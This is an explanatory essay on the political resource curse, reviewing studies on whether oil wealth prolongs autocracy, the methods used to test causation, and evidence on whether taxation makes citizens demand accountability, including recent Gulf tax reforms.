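Ahmadov's results do not fit this account well. In the meta-analysis, the effect of oil depended more on a country's broader economic and political institutions than on whether it had previously been a democracy. The difference may arise because most of the available studies measured levels of democracy rather than transitions.

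### Protection from rival autocrats

An autocracy can also fall to another autocracy. A 2004 study by the political scientist Benjamin Smith, who later co-wrote the skeptical review by Smith and Waldner, found that regimes with more oil wealth lasted longer in developing countries from 1960 to 1999. Smith counted a regime as having changed when its Polity score, which runs from −10 to 10, rose or fell by at least three points within three years. This measure combined moves toward and away from democracy, and included many changes within autocracies and within democracies. Wiens and colleagues counted 3,537 upward changes by this definition, compared with 121 transitions to democracy by their own. Smith's result is therefore evidence that oil goes with political stability in general, but weak evidence about democratization.

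Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, defined a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders can come from, which is closer to what people usually mean by the word. Under this definition, a Saudi king's death does not end the regime, because the next king comes from the same family. Qaddafi's coup and the Iranian revolution of 1979 both ended regimes. They tested separately whether oil protects autocracies from democratization and whether it protects them from being replaced by new autocracies.

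Research comparing countries with themselves over time found that oil helped autocracies survive by lowering the risk that a rival autocratic group would remove them, not by making democratization less likely. Similarly, in Smith and Waldner's figures for 1955 to 2010, more oil went with a lower risk that an autocratic regime would collapse, but in nearly every test it had no significant link to democratization. When Smith and Waldner treated five small Gulf monarchies as part of Saudi Arabia, the link to survival was no longer significant at the usual threshold, although the estimate for oil income per person shrank by only about a fifth.

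This conflicts with the finding that oil prevents democratization, and the evidence does not settle which is right. Wiens and colleagues object that counting all regime breakdowns together mixes two kinds of change, but their criticism does not apply to the main result here, which separates them. Method probably explains part of the conflict. Fixed effects, which compare each country with its own past, remove much bias but make poor use of the countries where autocracy has been most stable. Kuwait, for example, has never become a democracy, so comparing it with its own past reveals very little about what prevents it from becoming one.

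*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* also reports that dictatorships spend more on their militaries as their oil income rises, which may deter coups. If this is how oil protects autocrats, the usual rentier theory puts too much emphasis on citizens. Oil money would instead deter officers and other insiders who could seize power themselves, and it could do so even in a country where everyone still paid taxes.

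## Whether oil is the cause

Autocracy could last longer in oil-rich countries even if oil did nothing to prolong it. Governments influence how much oil is found and pumped, so a country's politics can affect its oil output. Industrialization, or something else, might shape both. Autocracies also publish fewer statistics, so researchers tend to leave out the countries they are trying to explain. Even a complete list of today's countries is a skewed sample, because oil helped determine which territories became states.

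Haber and Menaldo and their critics compared each country with its own past, but this does not fully solve any of these problems. Several researchers have therefore looked for differences in oil wealth that politics could not have caused.

### Whether politics determines the oil

Suppose a democracy and an autocracy have identical geology, but companies find 10 billion barrels of oil in the democracy and only 5 billion in the autocracy because they trust the democracy not to seize their wells. A researcher comparing the two will see more oil alongside more democracy. If oil harms democracy, this bias will make the harm look smaller than it is.

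Ross argues that if companies are reluctant to drill in badly governed countries, this would hide a resource curse rather than create one, because more of the known oil would be in well-governed countries. Recorded mineral assets per person are about 12 times greater in rich democracies than in low-income countries. Some of the best evidence comes from borders, where geology is nearly the same on both sides. The economists Cust and Harding, cited in Cassidy's *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (2015), found that where oil may lie on a national border, 95 percent more exploratory drilling takes place on the side with better institutions.

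Oil revenue and a country's form of government may have a common cause. In *Oil and Democracy*, Brooks and Kurtz (2016) argue from global data for 1970–2006 and from Latin American history that industrialization, especially where the state promotes it, produces both oil revenue and democracy. They conclude that oil is not necessarily a curse and may even help democracy.

Brooks and Kurtz's argument is a good reason to distrust simple correlations, but it doesn't easily explain a negative correlation between oil and democracy. If industrialization raises both, a study that doesn't account for it will make oil look better for democracy than it is. Studies that measure oil as a share of GDP are more likely to find a curse that isn't there, since industry raises GDP and so shrinks oil's share. Brooks and Kurtz also found that democracy spreads between neighbors within a region. This seems a more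 serious problem for the claim that oil hinders democracy, because many of the biggest oil producers are neighbors in the Middle East.

### Discoveries and geology

Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, used oil companies' records of discoveries instead of production figures. A government can decide how fast to pump, but it has much less control over when explorers find a giant field and how large the field is. Most countries made their major discoveries within a few years of each other, so Tsui could compare democracy scores before the peak in discoveries and about three decades after it.

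In countries that were not democracies, discovering 100 billion barrels of oil pushed the democracy score almost 20 points out of 100 below trend after 30 years. Tsui's summary for general readers gives about 15 points, roughly the gap between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. The effect was larger where the oil was higher-quality and cheaper to extract, as one would expect if the rent (income beyond the cost of production) is what matters. Discoveries made essentially no difference in democracies.

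Iraq started with about 100 billion barrels, and very few countries have ever found that much. If the effect is proportional, a find of 10 billion barrels would lower a country's democracy score by less than 2 points. The estimates also became less precise when Tsui measured discoveries per person. Discoveries still depend partly on how hard companies look, so some of the original problem remains.

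Cassidy avoided this by using geology. Petroleum forms in *sedimentary basins*, areas where the earth's crust sank and filled with sediment. Heat and pressure turned organic matter in the sediment into oil and gas, which collected in porous rock beneath a layer they could not pass through. Governments cannot create basins, although basins predict oil imperfectly.

Cassidy used basins as an *instrument*, something that changes a country's oil wealth and affects its politics only through that wealth. Suppose countries with more basin area pump $1,000 more oil per person and score 2 points lower on democracy. If the basins matter only because of the oil, then an extra $1,000 of oil per person lowers the democracy score by 2 points.

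More oil production between 1966 and 2008 led to less democracy, more corruption and lower tax revenue as a share of GDP. It also raised GDP per person without significantly harming the rest of the economy. In several versions of the analysis, the estimated harm was much larger than in ordinary regressions, which fits Ross's claim that the usual bias hides oil's harm. The harm to democracy and taxation was concentrated in countries where institutions had placed only weak limits on leaders in 1950–1965.

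The main weakness is that basins are unevenly spread around the world, so countries with many of them may differ in other ways. Cassidy checked nine characteristics that countries had before they became major producers. Only one, the Muslim share of the population in 1950, was strongly correlated with the basins. Controlling for it made the estimated effect on political institutions smaller, though still negative, and hardly changed the result for taxes. Cassidy also found no significant link between basins and democracy in years when the world produced very little oil. This is reassuring because oil could not have caused a link in those years.

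### Price windfalls

Changes in world oil prices are also beyond most governments' control. In *Revisiting the Resource Curse*, Ramsay (2011) used natural disasters as an instrument to study 48 oil producers from 1968 to 2002. An earthquake in Mexico should affect Saudi politics only by raising the price of oil. For each country, Ramsay therefore added up the damage from earthquakes, volcanoes, mudslides, storms and waves outside its own region.

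In the version with the most controls, each unit of distant damage (measured in logarithms) went with 0.117 more oil income per person, also in logarithms, and with a democracy score 0.042 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing one by the other gives an effect of about −0.36. Doubling a country's oil income would then cost it a quarter of the whole scale, almost eight times the estimate from an ordinary regression. (Ramsay describes nearly the same coefficient as a fall of 2 points, on a scale from −10 to 10, for a 3 percent rise in oil income. The arithmetic gives about 0.2 points.)

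The estimate is implausibly large, since it implies that the fourfold price rise of 1973–74 should have lowered the average producer's score by half the scale. The instrument was also weak in this version, below the statistical threshold that Ramsay used.

A deeper problem is that the regressions give every year its own baseline, which removes anything all countries share in a given year. That includes the world oil price, because Ramsay applied the same price to every producer. The remaining differences in "oil income" come from how much oil countries pumped per person. Similarly, one country has more distant damage than another in the same year only because its own region had less. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about price shocks, and may partly reflect that the Middle East has a lot of oil, few democracies and relatively few destructive storms.

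Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, avoided this problem by using the price of each country's main export, such as oil, gold or coffee. These prices move differently from one another, so Caselli and Tesei could account for worldwide trends and still compare countries. Most countries produce too little of their main export to affect its price, and the results did not depend on the few large producers.

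Windfalls made weaker autocracies more autocratic, but had no effect on democracies and virtually none on the most entrenched autocracies. In Kazakhstan, for example, President Nursultan Nazarbayev signed a law in 2002 that tightened the requirements for political parties, after the oil price had doubled over three years. The number of legal parties fell from 19 to 8, the government jailed two opposition leaders, and the country's score dropped from −4 to −6. El Salvador had a fraudulent election and a massacre of protesters in 1977, after coffee prices had been rising by 41 percent a year.

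Caselli and Tesei explain this with a model in which a ruler divides resource income between consumption and staying in power. More income makes office more valuable and pays for defending it. But each additional dollar spent on defending it adds less security than the one before, so a ruler who already spends heavily gains little by spending more.

One explanation for part of this is that Saudi Arabia was already at or near −10, the bottom of the scale, and could hardly fall further. Finding no effect on its score does not show that oil did nothing to keep the monarchy in place.

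### Single countries before and after

Average effects can hide large differences between countries. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil Discoveries and Democracy* estimated the effect separately for 12 countries, using *synthetic controls*. A synthetic control is a weighted average of countries without the event under study, chosen to resemble the country of interest before the event.

Suppose a country scores 0.30 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1 before it finds oil. No other country matches it, but a mix of 60 percent country A (0.20) and 40 percent country B (0.45) also comes to 0.30. Twenty years later A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.70, so the mix scores 0.58. If the oil country scores 0.35, the estimated effect of oil is −0.23. In real studies, researchers also match on income, education, trade and other characteristics. To see whether the gap could be due to chance, they repeat the exercise for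 each comparison country, pretending that it found oil in the same year. The result is convincing only if the real gap is larger than most of the fake ones.

In most of the 12 countries, democracy ended up lower than in the synthetic control. Countries that had been highly democratic beforehand showed no effect. Masi and Ricciuti used the peak of oil discoveries as the event, which they consider less dependent on exploration decisions than the first find. But by the time discoveries peak, a country may have been earning oil money for years, and its politics may already have changed. Twelve countries are also too few to establish a general rule about which countries avoid the effect.

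If oil sustains autocracy, losing it should weaken autocracy. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose production per person peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. That count alone is weak evidence, because much of the world was becoming more democratic for part of this time. But after 15 years, the countries had also gained about 9 points on a 100-point democracy scale relative to the trend among oil producers. For those that peaked after 1980, the gain was about 13 points.

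Scores had followed the general trend before the peak and started to rise right after it, so a slow change that began earlier is an unlikely explanation. Ten years after the peak, government revenue had fallen by about 10 percent of GDP. A war or political crisis could both cut oil production and bring political change, but Andersen and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the result. Even after the peak, the countries stayed much less democratic than those without oil. Countries whose production peaked after 1980 had been falling behind countries without oil, and the peak mainly stopped the gap from growing.

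### Missing statistics

Lall reports in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* that 27 of the 29 studies in Ahmadov's meta-analysis handled missing data mainly by dropping incomplete country-years. When this removes autocracies, it can make the resource curse look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on whether those autocracies had a lot of oil.

Lall reanalyzed seven studies with *multiple imputation*, a method that fills each gap in the data with several plausible values predicted from the rest. It runs the analysis separately on each completed dataset and averages the results. The more the results differ between datasets, the larger the final margin of error.

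Lall's reanalyses, which filled gaps in the data, undermined both the main finding of Ross's 2001 article and Haber and Menaldo's finding of no oil curse. They instead supported Andersen and Ross's argument that the curse has existed only since governments nationalized their oil industries in the 1970s. Lall is therefore skeptical of the field's methods but supports a version of its conclusion.

Imputation works well only if the available data largely explain why figures are missing. This assumption fails when a government hides its accounts because of what is in them. Lall argues, probably correctly, that even then imputation is nearly always better than dropping the country. But imputation cannot fix other problems. A reanalysis of Ramsay's data, for instance, retains any flaws in the disaster instrument.

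### States that exist because of oil

Imputation cannot recover data on countries that never came to exist. Waldner and Smith argue in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that the small Gulf monarchies survived as sovereign states partly because they had oil. This makes the survivorship bias in the data a form of *collider bias*. A collider is a variable that two others both affect, and looking only at cases with one value of the collider can create a correlation between its causes even if they are unrelated.

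Imagine 200 small territories, 100 with oil and 100 without. In each group, 50 have ruling families who will never share power, and the other 50 will become democracies. Oil has no effect on whether a territory becomes a democracy. Larger neighbors then absorb many of the territories, but a foreign power protects the ruling families that have oil.

| | Monarchies that survive | Democracies that survive | Autocratic share of surviving states |
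|---|---|---|---|
| With oil | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50% |
| Without oil | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 20% |

Among states that exist today, oil states are two and a half times as likely as others to be autocracies. Oil kept some autocratic states from disappearing, but it did not make any government more autocratic. Survival is a collider because it depends on both oil and the type of rule, so studying only surviving states produces a misleading correlation between the two.

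Between 1968 and 1971, as Britain prepared to leave the Gulf, nine sheikhdoms under its protection negotiated to form a federation. Seven became the United Arab Emirates, while Qatar and Bahrain became separate states. In the book *Fueling Sovereignty*, the political scientist Naosuke Mukoyama argues that Qatar and Bahrain became separate because only they had both early oil development and a colonial protectorate. *Colonial Oil and State-Making*, also by Mukoyama, argues that oil influenced where the borders between states went, so its effect went beyond protecting states that already existed.

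Waldner and Smith say their model describes only the Arabian Peninsula. But Phenomenal World's *Oil in the Imperial Periphery* (2025) includes Brunei among the small colonies that oil politics helped become independent, so the problem may extend slightly beyond the peninsula.

After correcting for the bias, Waldner and Smith found that oil had a negligible effect on the survival of autocracies. It is unclear how reassuring this finding is. If Saudi Arabia had absorbed Kuwait and Qatar, their people would still live under an oil-funded monarchy. Counting the small states separately makes one case look like several, which is a good reason not to do it. But a ruling family that keeps its throne because foreigners want its oil has still benefited politically from oil, though through outside protection rather than independence from taxpayers.

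The bias cannot easily explain large autocracies outside the Gulf. Ross points out that between 1960 and 2008 no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy. The countries that stayed autocratic included Russia, Angola and Gabon, which do not owe their existence to Gulf oil politics. However, Smith and Waldner show that outcomes since the early 1980s differed greatly by region. Latin American producers became democratic, Middle Eastern producers did not, and most African producers made some progress and then stalled. Southeast Asian producers split between new democracies and lasting dictatorships. Smith and Waldner also find signs that oil helped some new democracies consolidate.

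### Oil money without oil

After prices rose in 1973, oil producers could not spend all their new income at home, and large amounts of it reached governments that had no oil. This allows a test of whether the money matters apart from the oil industry and the places where it operates. Ahmed, Schwab and Werker, in *The political transfer problem*, followed three flows:

- Gulf states gave aid, much of it to Muslim countries without oil. Between 1974 and 1994 it made up about 13.5 percent of all foreign aid.
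- Banks lent Gulf deposits, known as petrodollars, to Latin American governments. The loans exceeded $7.5 billion a year in the late 1970s, or about a fifth of the region's exports.
- The Soviet Union sold oil cheaply to its Eastern European allies relative to the manufactured goods it bought from them. The subsidy was worth somewhere between $30 billion and $100 billion in 1984 dollars.

When oil prices fell in the mid-1980s, these transfers shrank. Lower oil prices were associated with more democracy in Latin America and Eastern Europe. In the Muslim countries, they had no discernible effect on democracy but were associated with more civil war.

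Ahmed and colleagues explain the difference by how widely a country's institutions spread government money. A government with plenty of outside income can afford enough force to deter any challenge, but loses that ability when the income falls. Both sides can then accept elections if the loser would still get a decent share of the money, but they are more likely to fight if the winner takes nearly everything.

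The evidence is only suggestive, because other events affected the same regions at the same time. Latin America had a debt crisis, and Eastern Europe's governments lost Soviet military backing. The statistical tests control for the end of the Cold War, but with only three groups of countries, many explanations are possible. Governments also have to repay loans, unlike rent. Still, the results fit the view that oil matters politically because it gives rulers money they don't have to collect from their people. They also suggest that a government can lose such money without becoming more accountable.

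### Which claims survive

Large oil incomes have probably helped existing autocracies last since about 1980. This is the claim that has held up best. Tsui's work on oil discoveries, Cassidy's work on basins and the declines after peak production all support it, and no single flaw would easily explain all three. The size of the effect is much less certain, because estimates depend on how researchers measure oil and treat the Gulf states. The simplest form of reverse causation, in which autocracies look oil-rich because they extract more, is unlikely to explain the link.

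The narrower claim that windfalls make weak autocracies harsher has moderate support, mainly from Caselli and Tesei, although the result for commodities other than oil strengthens the case.

The claim that oil undermines established democracies has little support. Studies by Tsui, by Caselli and Tesei, and by Masi and Ricciuti found no such effect. But Lall found that oil and other nontax income destabilized democracies after 1980, so the question is open, particularly for weak democracies.

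Herb (2017) notes in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse* that hardly anyone still defends the idea of a uniform, worldwide resource curse. He argues that resource income works through many channels, sometimes in opposite directions, and that careful case studies can separate these channels better than a global average can.

None of these designs establishes that oil protects rulers by freeing them from the need for taxpayers. Cassidy's tax result comes closest because it shows that oil leads governments to collect less tax, but not that people who pay less tax demand less from their rulers.

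## Governments that do not need taxpayers

Lower taxes can help an autocrat with oil stay in power only if people who pay tax demand more from their rulers. In what scholars call a *fiscal bargain*, rulers give taxpayers some say in government, and taxpayers resist taxes less in return. The standard example is England, where kings who needed money for wars had to ask Parliament for it, and Parliament demanded concessions. A ruler with enough oil revenue can fund the government without making this bargain.

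### How the bargain is supposed to work

The argument has three steps:

1. *Rulers need taxpayers to cooperate.* Force alone is an expensive way to collect taxes.
2. *Taxpayers watch how the government spends their money.* They watch it more closely than they would watch money from elsewhere.
3. *Rulers give up some power in return for revenue.* They accept a legislature, audits or elections.

Suppose a country's people earn 100 in total. The ruler can collect 20 in tax by force, but spends 8 on informers and soldiers and keeps 12. If an assembly agrees to the tax, people pay 17, collection costs 2, and the ruler keeps 15. Consent gains the ruler 3, but in return the assembly helps decide how to spend the 15. If the ruler also receives 60 from oil, consent still gains only 3, but the assembly would have a say over 75. Oil therefore makes bargaining with an assembly less attractive, even to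 a ruler who still collects taxes.

Each step can fail. A government needs little cooperation if it can tax a few large companies, collect duties at ports, or have employers deduct tax from wages. The absolute monarchies of France and Russia taxed their peasants heavily for centuries without their consent. Taxpayers may not monitor government spending, since checking the accounts takes effort and everyone else shares the benefit. Or people may watch oil money as closely as tax money because they think it belongs to them. A ruler facing angry taxpayers can also lower the tax, improve services or arrest the people complaining, without giving anyone a vote.

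Democratization may depend more on what people get for their taxes than on how much they pay. In a 2004 comparison of countries, Ross found that democratization was associated with high taxes relative to government spending, rather than with high taxes alone.

### Whether people guard tax money more closely

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested the second step with 1,863 adults in Blora, a district on Java that got most of its revenue from central government transfers and expected more from oil and gas. Canvassers visited participants at home and paid them for their time. One group received 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar, and kept it. The canvasser then laid out a separate 10,000 rupiah to represent the district's revenue per person and explained that 8,000 of it represented windfalls such as central transfers and natural resource revenue.

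People in the other group each received 14,000 rupiah but had to pay 4,000 of it as a simulated tax, and the canvasser added 6,000 from other sources to that payment. Everyone in both groups ended up with 10,000 rupiah of their own and another 10,000 on the board. The groups differed only in the tax payment and in the emphasis on where the district's money came from.

The tax made people 5 percentage points more likely to say they would monitor the budget. Participants could also return a postcard rating the district government, which meant walking about ten minutes to a mailbox. The tax raised the share who used the card to complain by 6 points, but it did not raise the share who returned a card at all, or people's willingness to take part in politics more generally. (According to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, researchers who reran the data and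 code in 2022 reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked.)

Half of each group also learned how the district had really spent its money, including that only about 30 percent had gone to programs and services for citizens. Learning this raised the share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed, by about 44 points in both groups. It also increased action at least as much in the windfall group as in the tax group. People apparently objected to waste wherever the money came from, and paying tax mainly made them more likely to look for it. If so, publishing the accounts might have much of the same effect as taxation. But the tax was only about 40 cents, and Paler measured its effects within a day or so.

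The economist Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighborhoods among the city's 356. Most residents had never paid a formal tax before. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. It also raised the share of residents who attended a town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government by about 5 percentage points, or roughly a third. If only the people who paid had changed their behavior, the tax would have had to prompt more than 40 percent of them to start participating. It seems more likely that being asked to pay led some residents to participate even though they did not pay. Weigel attributes the effect partly to the campaign showing residents that the state was capable of doing something, and so worth making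 demands on.

The Congo result is better evidence than the Indonesian one because it involved real money and real tax collectors. But the government itself had set up the meetings and evaluation forms. The experiment showed that residents used them when they were offered, but not whether residents could have forced a reluctant government to offer them.

Experiments in Ghana and Uganda give less support to the theory. The political scientist Lucy Martin ran laboratory games in Uganda in which players could pay to punish a leader who kept too much of a common fund. Players who had paid into the fund from their own earnings demanded more from the leader than those whose fund came from outside. But in six experiments across the two countries that directly compared taxes with oil money and foreign aid, Martin, Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson found that people were about as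 willing to hold leaders to account for one as for another. In related work, they found that people demanded more when they felt the money was theirs, and that many felt this about oil and aid as well as taxes.

These null results also have a weakness, because Uganda had not yet begun to produce oil and its citizens had no experience of a government funded by it. The results still make it hard to believe that people are naturally indifferent to how a government spends oil money.

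### Royalties and taxes in local government

Experiments can measure whether people pay attention, but not whether attention improves government. Colombia's municipalities allow a comparison because they are funded by a mix of local taxes, central transfers and royalties from oil and coal. In *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, Martínez (2016) followed 969 of these municipalities from 2005 to 2011.

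Martínez used changes in tax and royalty income that mayors had not caused. For taxes, these came from a national agency's reassessments of property values. The agency mostly decided the timing, and a reassessment raised property tax revenue by about 25 percent. For royalties, Martínez used changes in the world price of oil, which Colombia is too small an exporter to affect.

An extra 10,000 pesos per person in property tax, about $4 at the time, raised school enrollment by 1.4 percent and improved a water quality score by 14 percent. The same amount in royalties had almost no effect, even though the law reserved at least three quarters of royalties for education, health and water until a municipality met its targets. Martínez describes the tax effects as at least ten times larger, but the exact ratio means little when the effect of royalties is close to zero. Neither taxes nor royalties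 reduced infant mortality. Higher royalties also made a national watchdog more likely to prosecute mayors and remove them from office.

Martínez found that the municipalities spent their royalties, but that services in the oil-rich ones had not improved after seven years. This weakens an explanation for the difference that doesn't involve accountability, which is that careful mayors might not hire teachers with royalties that could disappear the next year. Higher oil prices also came with more guerrilla activity in producing areas, but accounting for this barely changed the estimates.

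The Colombian results support the idea that local governments use tax money better than royalties. They provide little evidence about bargaining, because a national agency raised the tax base and mayors did not have to offer anything in return. Protests over public services seemed to become more common with higher taxes and less common with higher royalties, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

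In Brazil, much of the oil royalty money paid to local governments seems to have disappeared. In *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, Caselli and Michaels (2009) examined the royalties that the state-controlled oil company Petrobras pays for offshore oil. They compared 31 coastal areas with offshore oil to 156 with no oil. In the 25 municipalities with the most oil per person, royalties supplied about 30 percent of revenue in 2000. Local governments with oil reported spending more on housing, schools, health, transport and payments to households. Yet housing, public services, roads and household incomes improved much less than the reported spending implied, and in some cases not at all. Caselli and Michaels call the difference "missing money" and suspect embezzlement. Several of the largest producing municipalities had scandals involving their mayors, and residents surveyed in the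 biggest one knew little about how much oil money their town received. Presidente Kennedy, a town with record oil revenue per person, still had poor infrastructure when Inside Climate News reported on it in *'Where's the Money Going?'* in 2025.

Caselli and Michaels found no sign that these local governments had cut taxes to offset the royalties, though later research on Brazil did find weaker local tax collection, mainly where royalties were very large. If residents kept paying about as much tax while the oil money disappeared, their ignorance of the windfall probably mattered more than any tax relief.

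*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) shows how voters' ignorance of the budget can protect a corrupt mayor. Suppose voters reelect any mayor who delivers services worth 80. With a budget of 100, a mayor can steal 20 and survive. If the budget rises to 130 and voters don't notice, the mayor can steal 50. Office then becomes more attractive to dishonest people, so worse candidates run and the incumbent faces weaker opponents.

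Researchers have studied the effects of federal transfers to Brazilian municipalities, which jump when a town's population passes certain thresholds. Towns just above and just below a threshold should otherwise be alike. Larger transfers led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor, and according to Todesco's *More Transfers, More Corruption*, incumbents also became more likely to win reelection. None of this money came from oil royalties, and much of it came from Brazilians' federal taxes. The harm therefore seems to come from money that local voters don't see themselves paying, and oil is one of several sources of such money. *The Effect of Oil Windfalls on Corruption* (Baragwanath Vogel, 2020) makes a similar argument about offshore royalties.

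Outside money does not always have this effect. Martínez cites a study of Norwegian municipalities in which extra hydropower income reduced spending efficiency less than other extra revenue did.

### Losing the ability to tax

A government that stops collecting a tax may later find it hard to start again, because collecting it requires registers of people and property, trained officials, courts that settle disputes, and citizens who are used to paying. Economists call the ability to raise revenue from a broad base *fiscal capacity*.

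Colombia changed its royalty rules in 2012, taking money from producing areas and spreading it across the country. In *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast*, Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter (2025) used the legal formula for sharing the money to estimate how local taxes responded. For each extra peso of royalties, municipalities collected about 82 cents less in tax. Municipalities that stood to lose from the reform replaced about 78 cents of each lost peso by collecting more tax.

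The averages in the study suggest a smaller effect. After the reform, royalties per person rose by about 102,000 pesos a year in municipalities that produced no oil, gas or coal, and by about 49,000 in those that did. Tax revenue rose by 82,000 pesos in the nonproducers and 105,000 in the producers. The nonproducers gained 53,000 pesos more in royalties than the producers and 23,000 less in tax, or about 43 cents less tax for each extra peso of royalties. This is only a crude comparison, but it makes near-total replacement of taxes by royalties look doubtful.

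The municipalities that lost royalties had evidently kept enough capacity to collect more tax when they needed to. *The impact of administrative efficiency on Colombian municipalities' fiscal effort* (Collazos-Ortiz and Schakel, 2024) found that, among producing municipalities, those with more efficient administrations made a greater fiscal effort. A country that has never had an income tax would probably find it much harder to raise more tax.

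Democracies also cut taxes when they receive resource money. *Is there a fiscal resource curse?* (Masi, Savoia and Sen, 2024) cites a study of American states in which each extra dollar of resource revenue reduced other revenue by 25 cents, raised spending by 43 cents and added 32 cents to savings. Voters may want some of the money back. An autocrat can have another motive. The paper also cites research by Eoin McGuirk, who found that political elites ease tax enforcement when resource income rises, to reduce citizens' pressure for accountability.

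Their own study covers 62 developing countries from 1995 to 2015. They measured fiscal capacity by the share of ordinary tax revenue, leaving out resources, that came from taxes on income, profits and capital gains. These taxes are among the hardest to collect, and they made up 30 percent of the total on average. For resources, they used the share of a country's wealth that consisted of oil, gas, coal and minerals. They then tested whether the effect depended on *executive constraints*, a score from 0 to 6 for how far institutions such as legislatures and courts limit a ruler's power:

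effect of one more point of resource wealth ≈ −0.61 + 0.15 × executive constraints

Where rulers faced no constraints, one more percentage point of resource wealth lowered the income tax share by an estimated 0.61 points. The estimated effect reaches zero at a constraint score of about 4 and is statistically distinguishable from zero only at scores of 0 and 1. Masi and colleagues explain that where a legislature or an audit office examines the budget every year, somebody outside the ruler's circle can object when the government neglects its tax system. For oil alone, the estimated reduction was still 0.42 points at a score of 3, so oil may require stronger constraints than other resources.

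The finding fits Cassidy's result that oil weakened taxation mainly where institutions had placed few limits on leaders. It suggests that institutions that already restrain a ruler can preserve a tax system, which is a different claim from taxes creating those institutions. Norway also fits this pattern, since it kept taxing its citizens after it found oil.

But the income tax share is an awkward measure of capacity. It falls when a government introduces a value-added tax, even though the government has learned to collect a new tax. Masi and colleagues checked their results with three other measures of tax revenue, but the problem is especially relevant to the Gulf.

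### New taxes in the Gulf

If people accept autocracy because they pay no tax and receive generous benefits, they should demand more when a ruler starts to tax them and cut their benefits. The Gulf monarchies' policies since oil prices collapsed in 2014 provide a test. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019), a summary of research by Jim Krane, reports that at least nine Middle Eastern governments raised prices for fuel, electricity or water, some of which had not changed in 50 years. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain introduced a 5 percent value-added tax in 2018 and 2019, and Oman followed in 2021. Saudi Arabia tripled its rate to 15 percent in 2020, and Bahrain doubled its rate in 2022.

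In 2025 Oman went further and decreed the first personal income tax in the Gulf. The tax is due to start in 2028, at 5 percent of annual income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000). Only about 1 percent of the population earns more than that.

Krane concludes that Gulf citizens mostly accepted the loss of cheap fuel and freedom from tax without demanding democracy, and that these benefits were closer to customary privileges than to rights. Many scholars had thought no Gulf ruler could safely withdraw them. But Krane also describes greater repression during the reforms, so people may have kept quiet because protest had become more dangerous.

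The governments met very little political resistance and gave very little in return. Saudi Arabia has not held even municipal elections since 2015. Qatar, which had not introduced a value-added tax, elected most of its advisory council for the first time in 2021 but abolished those elections by referendum in 2024. Omanis protested in 2021, a few weeks after their country introduced its value-added tax, but they mainly wanted jobs, which the sultan promised them.

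This counts against the claim that any new tax brings pressure for representation. It is a weaker test of the version in which people care about what they get for their money. Suppose a Saudi civil servant earns 15,000 riyals a month and buys goods worth 8,000 before tax. The state gets 1,200 riyals of the salary back, so the tax works much like an 8 percent pay cut. The civil servant still depends on the government for income, and the government is taxing money that it paid out of oil revenue.

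Foreigners also pay a good part of these taxes. They make up around 40 percent of the population in Saudi Arabia and nearly 90 percent in the United Arab Emirates, and a government can deport a foreign taxpayer who asks for representation.

Governments also softened the changes. Saudi Arabia began cash payments to poorer households shortly before its value-added tax took effect, and added a temporary monthly allowance of 1,000 riyals for state employees. Krane argues that rulers can change the form of benefits as long as the total stays roughly constant. Citizens may also value different benefits than rulers expect. Using survey experiments in Qatar, *Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) found that public goods open to every citizen mattered more for upholding the bargain than private favors, which go mostly to the elite.

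Kuwait reverses the order the theory predicts, because its citizens had more say in government while they paid almost no tax and lost it shortly before the state began to tax more. For decades Kuwait had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf, and its members used their power to resist taxes and protect subsidies. After the government raised gasoline prices in 2016, members demanded that it back down. The emir dissolved parliament that October, and opposition candidates won about half the seats in the next election. In 2024 a new emir suspended parliament for up to four years. By the start of 2025 the government had decreed a 15 percent tax on the profits of large multinational companies.

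The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 put Gulf budgets under much greater pressure by restricting their oil shipments. Saudi Arabia's tax income does not depend directly on those shipments, although a long fall in oil revenue would eventually shrink it too. Kuwait has no comparable tax income. If the value-added tax that the IMF recommends applied to 20 billion dinars of spending a year, it would raise 1 billion, less than a seventh of Kuwait's deficit in the fiscal year that ended in March, which included only about a month of the war.

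## Economies that do not need citizens as workers

People who pay no taxes may still have power over a government that needs their work. Strikes by tens of thousands of oil workers in 1978 helped bring down the Shah of Iran, whom a tax boycott would hardly have troubled. Oil income can replace taxes, but the government still has to hire people to do the work. Workers' power in an oil state therefore depends on who they are and how easily the government can replace them.

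### How few people oil needs

In 2025, Aramco earned about $2.5 million for each of its roughly 75,000 employees, after paying their wages but before income taxes. An average American factory worker adds a little over $200,000 a year to the value of what the factory makes, before wages are subtracted.

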